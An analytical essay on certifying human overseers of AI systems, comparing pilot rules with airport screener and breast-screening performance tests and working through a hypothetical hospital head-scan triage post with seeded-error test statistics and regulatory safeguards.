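Regulators could give AI overseers performance tests like those for airline pilots if the two jobs were similar enough. Both involve watching systems that are right nearly all the time, but they differ in ways that make some lessons from aviation apply less strongly to AI oversight and others more strongly.

### How far the comparison with pilots holds

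A pilot who stays on one airliner model can expect its autopilot to behave next year much as it does now, and needs a new type rating to switch models. Developers update AI systems more often, and Gaube and colleagues point out that the time from development to use is getting shorter. What an overseer learned about a system's mistakes last year may no longer apply, so an experience requirement is even harder to justify for AI overseers than for pilots. The type rating is a better precedent because it ties the qualification to a particular system.

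AI overseers also handle far more cases than pilots do. A short-haul pilot may make several hundred flights a year, while a clinician could check tens of thousands of AI outputs. The FAA argues for fixed training hours on the grounds that certification is typically a single evaluation. That argument is weaker for an employer that can observe thousands of decisions by each overseer.

Errors can take much longer to discover in medicine than in the cockpit. According to *Look how far we have come*, a paper on training breast-screening readers, only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in rich countries have cancer, and screenings are one to three years apart. Audits can therefore take several years to show whether a reader meets national standards. This slow feedback strengthens the doubts about whether people learn oversight simply by doing it.

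Pilots train at established schools and can build up hours in light aircraft without endangering passengers, but hardly anyone can build up hundreds of hours of overseeing AI before taking a job that involves it. However, recorded cases are much cheaper than a full flight simulator. A hospital can replay last year's scans, including the AI's mistakes, on an ordinary workstation. Practising on staged failures should therefore be easier to arrange for many AI overseers than for pilots.

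AI overseers vary more than pilots in how much time they have to override a system. The Colgan captain had seconds to respond to the stall warning, whereas a clinician who reviews scans may have minutes. With more time, trained reactions matter less and knowledge of the subject matters more, so the evidence on stall recovery is of little use for jobs like the clinician's. At the other extreme, Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to supervise systems of many interacting AI agents in real time. Such systems may need built-in limits before anyone deploys them, because no qualification would let an overseer keep up.

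### Two jobs that already use performance tests

Airport security screeners are in some ways closer to AI overseers than pilots are, because they look for rare threats in thousands of similar images. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs most US screeners, requires recruits to complete 40 hours in the classroom and 60 hours on the job. They must also pass certification tests, and pass them again every year. While they work, software projects pictures of guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and role players try to carry prohibited items past them.

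The projected threats are a form of seeded error, and screeners' scores on them are related to how they handle real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests with real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. That would correspond to a pass rate of about 85%, compared with the average of 79%.

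Breast-screening readers in the UK take a different kind of test. All of them must take part in a scheme that issues a set of 60 mostly difficult cases twice a year, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their everyday results. Readers who found many cancers in practice had higher test scores than readers who both found few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

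These results show that tests can identify people who are better at catching rare problems, but not that those people would resist a machine's wrong advice. The X-ray machines in the airport study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners had no automated advice to rely on.

### Four designs for one post

To compare the costs of the possible requirements, suppose a hospital uses AI to sort head scans by urgency. A radiologist reads the urgent scans at once and the routine ones the next day. Meanwhile, a clinician reviews the AI's sorting and can move a scan to the urgent list. The hospital has 20 of these reviewers, and each checks 100 scans in an eight-hour shift and works 200 shifts a year. The AI marks 80 of the 100 scans as routine, but once every two shifts, one of those 80 shows a bleed that cannot wait. All these figures are invented.

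**Minimum hours.** The hospital could require 1,000 hours of supervised reviewing. At best, this would teach newcomers what normal scans and normal AI output look like. They would see 12,500 scans, including about 62 with bleeds the AI missed, but they would learn from a missed bleed only if they caught it or someone told them about it. They would have about a 22% chance of seeing a type of failure that occurs once in 50,000 scans. If the requirement fails, it will probably be because newcomers learn how rarely checking makes a difference and then check less.

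This is also the most expensive design, because a qualified colleague has to check each newcomer's work for 125 shifts, or more than seven months. There is better evidence for requiring experience in reading scans, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected more of the AI's wrong suggestions than the others did. The hospital could require that experience without requiring any hours with the AI.

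A prescribed two-day course could take reviewers through recorded scans that this AI got wrong, including bleeds it missed and healthy scans it marked urgent. The Berlin experiments suggest that this would help, at least with the kinds of error the course covers. If the course failed, it would probably be because it had become a formality or fallen behind the software. At nine of the ten US airports where GAO interviewed staff, officials said screeners learned some procedural changes from binders, which they signed to confirm they had read them. Screeners said this did not ensure that they understood how to apply the changes.

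Two days for 20 reviewers comes to 320 working hours, and some of that time would be needed again with each major update. Somebody also has to build the set of cases. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, experienced radiologists choose the UK's breast-screening test cases and mark the cancers using pathology reports of where the biopsies were taken. Such a collection would cost each hospital much less if hospitals shared it.

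**A one-off certificate**, earned by passing an examination before the first shift, could keep out people who can't recognise a bleed, and a reviewer could take it to another hospital that uses the same system. The examination would also take little time. *Radiologist Self-training* reports that a 60-case breast-screening test takes about two hours, so testing all 20 reviewers would take about 40 hours in total. The likely problem is that the certificate would remain valid after the AI had changed or the reviewer's skill had faded.

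Pass rates can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. The first-attempt pass rate on TSA's annual tests dipped in 2010, which officials attributed to stricter marking after agency staff took over from an outside contractor. The rate rose in 2015, after TSA allowed practice runs and spread the tests over the year.

**Repeated tests with seeded errors.** The hospital could insert two old scans with known bleeds into each shift, marked as routine, and record whether the reviewer caught them. Of the four designs, only this one measures performance on the job throughout a person's employment. The seeded errors would also give reviewers practice. Buser and colleagues note that people are less likely to spot a target when it is rare, and the seeds here would make bleeds wrongly marked as routine five times as common.

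Seeded tests can fail in several ways. An earlier study found that about a third of the projected threats at one airport looked unrealistic, so some were probably too easy to spot. Screeners may also come to assume that every threat is a projection and that a bag without a projection is safe. In a hospital, the software must withdraw a seeded scan before it delays a real patient's treatment. The tests take about 2% of each reviewer's working time, or 32 hours a year, for a total of 640 hours across the department.

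For this post, the evidence favours choosing clinicians who can already read head scans, giving them a short course on the AI's known failures and an entry test, and then checking them regularly with seeded errors. It gives little reason to also require a minimum number of hours with the AI. This evidence is indirect, because no study has tested the combination on AI overseers.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

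A test can be too short to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If a reviewer catches each seeded error independently with probability p, the chance of catching all n is pⁿ. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of a perfect score on 29 seeded errors. A perfect score on 29 is therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90%. A perfect score on 28 is not quite enough, because the chance is 5.2%, above the 5% limit.

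This test protects patients from weak reviewers but fails most good ones. Someone who truly catches 95% would pass only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). If all 20 of the hospital's reviewers were that good, 15 or 16 would fail.

Letting people retake the test would not solve the problem, because a pass would provide less assurance. A reviewer who truly catches 90% would have a 21% chance of at least one perfect score in five attempts. A longer test that allows some misses is a better solution. In every row of the table, a reviewer who catches 90% has just under a 5% chance of passing.

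| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance if it is 99% | Shifts needed at two per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% | 15 |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% | 23 |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | Over 99% | 52 |
| 239 | 16 | 91% | Over 99% | 120 |

A test that is fair to both patients and good reviewers therefore takes about seven months at two seeded errors per shift. If the developer updates the AI every three months, no reviewer will finish the test on a single version. The hospital could seed more errors, but this would take more time and make the work less like normal reviewing.

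The hospital can estimate the whole department's average catch rate after an update much sooner than any one person's. Twenty reviewers working 200 shifts a year would see 239 seeded errors in about 11 days, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the average but provides little information about any individual. The hospital could use these early results to decide whether everyone needs more training, and wait for individual results before removing anyone from the job.

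The airport data lead to similar numbers by another method. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test k times as long will have reliability

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On average, screeners needed to see 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. They needed 214 for 0.8, the usual minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, and 481 for 0.9. This increase follows from the formula, under which raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a test about 1.7 times as long.

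The test also became less informative as screeners' scores rose. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projected threats in the first six months of the study and 189 in the last six. When nearly everyone scores close to 100%, the results hardly distinguish one screener from another. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

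A score on seeded errors can also overstate the catch rate for real ones. Screeners caught a smaller share of the real items in covert tests than of the projected threats. A hospital that needs reviewers to catch 90% of real missed bleeds may therefore have to set the pass mark above 90% or use more realistic seeded errors.

### Scoring false alarms

The hospital also has to score wrong overrides, because a reviewer who moved every scan to the urgent list would pass any of the tests in the table. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the missed bleeds but also moves 5% of the correctly sorted routine scans. That adds about four unnecessary scans per shift to an urgent list of about 20, which delays treatment for the patients who are urgent. Only about one in nine of the scans this reviewer moves would show a bleed, compared with more than one in three if the wrong-override rate were 1%.

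Airport screening shows how easily a test can leave out false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false-alarm rates because the system recorded only the total number of real bags screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for oversized liquids or electronics left in the bag.

The head-scan hospital could identify unnecessary overrides without seeding, because a radiologist reads every routine scan by the next day. Ten shifts would provide about 800 correctly sorted scans, enough to estimate a wrong-override rate of 2% to within about one percentage point. The radiologist's reports would also show the real bleeds that each reviewer missed, but at one every two shifts, those would accumulate slowly. The hospital therefore needs seeding mainly to measure the catch rate.

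Feedback on false alarms may also change how people work. In October 2021 the UK breast-screening scheme offered readers an optional set of cases designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. Chen and colleagues found that the 317 readers who took part in the rounds before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. Fewer recalls are an improvement only if readers still find the cancers, so a hospital should check both recall and cancer detection rates after any such training.

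Seeded tests work less well where people disagree about what counts as an error. A later scan or operation can confirm a bleed, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which a system cannot satisfy all at once. A seeded test could still check whether someone overseeing recruitment software notices that it has misread a candidate's degree, but it cannot settle whether the software was right to prefer one qualified candidate to another.

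### When the job defeats the overseer

The most serious objection to all four designs is that they may improve the wrong thing. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents that called for human oversight. He found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although most research suggested that people could not do this reliably. He argues that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies shift the blame for harm onto junior staff. A certificate could make this worse, because an employer could say that the person who missed an error was fully qualified.

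A heavy workload can keep even a competent overseer from doing the job well, because better qualifications don't add time to review each case. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

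Employers can also discourage overseers from using the skills they have. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and arrangements that make overseers responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. In the head-scan example, a reviewer who could comment on a scan but not move it would prevent few injuries, however many bleeds they noticed.

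These are strong arguments against relying on hours, courses or certificates alone, because an overseer can have all three and still face an impossible job. They are weaker against seeding errors in everyday work, which tests the person, the interface and the workload together. If a reviewer catches 95% of missed bleeds in a quiet room but 75% during normal shifts, the working conditions are probably the problem. The hospital would then have reason to reduce the number of scans or improve the display, and another course would probably achieve little.

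A minimum standard may also help overseers change those conditions. A reviewer qualified for 100 scans per shift has a reason to refuse 300, and may be harder to replace with someone who will agree. The evidence for this is thin, though, and comes mostly from arguments about pilots' bargaining power. To provide real protection, the standard should state the maximum workload at which it is valid and require the employer to respect an overseer's decision to stop the system.

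Green's proposal is compatible with performance testing. Green would have an agency justify using the algorithm, provide evidence that any proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it, rather than simply abandon human oversight and let the algorithm decide alone. Walter (2023) similarly argues that human monitors should be used only in cases where they have proven effective. A trial with seeded errors could provide such evidence before a hospital buys the software.

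Some overseers may do well in such a trial. In a more recent experiment, wrong AI risk estimates barely affected fourth- and fifth-year radiology residents, so Green's broad pessimism does not apply to every group of overseers. But if capable reviewers with enough time still miss too many errors, the hospital should not count them as a safeguard, and would have to reduce the risk another way or do without the AI.

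### Safeguards from the pilot dispute

Legislators should avoid writing a number into law without evidence for it. A 90% catch rate chosen because it is a round figure would be as arbitrary as 1,500 flight hours. The law could require performance tests and leave the pass mark to a regulator that must publish its reasons and data. The regulator should also consider how many reviewers a stricter pass mark would exclude, because a shortage of reviewers could cancel out the gain in skill.

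Hospitals should report each reviewer's training, experience, workload, catch rate and wrong overrides to a shared database, so that researchers could test whether any of the requirements improve performance. The hospital in the example would generate 8,000 seeded errors a year. Distinguishing a catch rate of 85% from one of 90% takes roughly 700 seeded errors in each group. A fair comparison would need more than that, and several hospitals on each side, because results from the same reviewer or hospital tend to be similar. Even so, it might take months, whereas fatal airline accidents are so rare that decades of data would not settle the question about pilots.

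A rule alone does not ensure that the data are collected. TSA required every airport to report its results on projected threats, but in 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported none. Some had switched off the projection software for an extended period because it did not work with their new X-ray machines. An AI regulator could prevent this by requiring a hospital to show that seeding works with a new version of an AI system before using that version on patients.

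An independent party should also run some of the tests. When a contractor repeated TSA's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports said they struggled to find role players screeners would not recognise. Developers and training companies also have a financial interest in the results, so they should not be the only ones choosing the seeded errors.

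The law should also set a date for reviewing the standard, perhaps three years after it takes effect. Before the standard takes effect, the regulator should state which results would lead it to raise, lower or abolish each requirement. Hospitals could adopt the standard at different times, in random order, so that those using it can be compared with those still waiting. The standard should stay in force until employers have reported enough data, because letting it lapse without that data would give employers who disliked it a reason not to report.

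Finally, equivalent routes should be open to anyone who meets the criteria, to avoid disputes like those over which pilots deserved a reduction in hours. For AI reviewers, the regulator could publish the pass mark and let candidates take the same test whether they trained at a university, in another country or on the job. A radiographer who catches as many missed bleeds as a doctor, with no more false alarms, should be able to qualify for the post without a medical degree.
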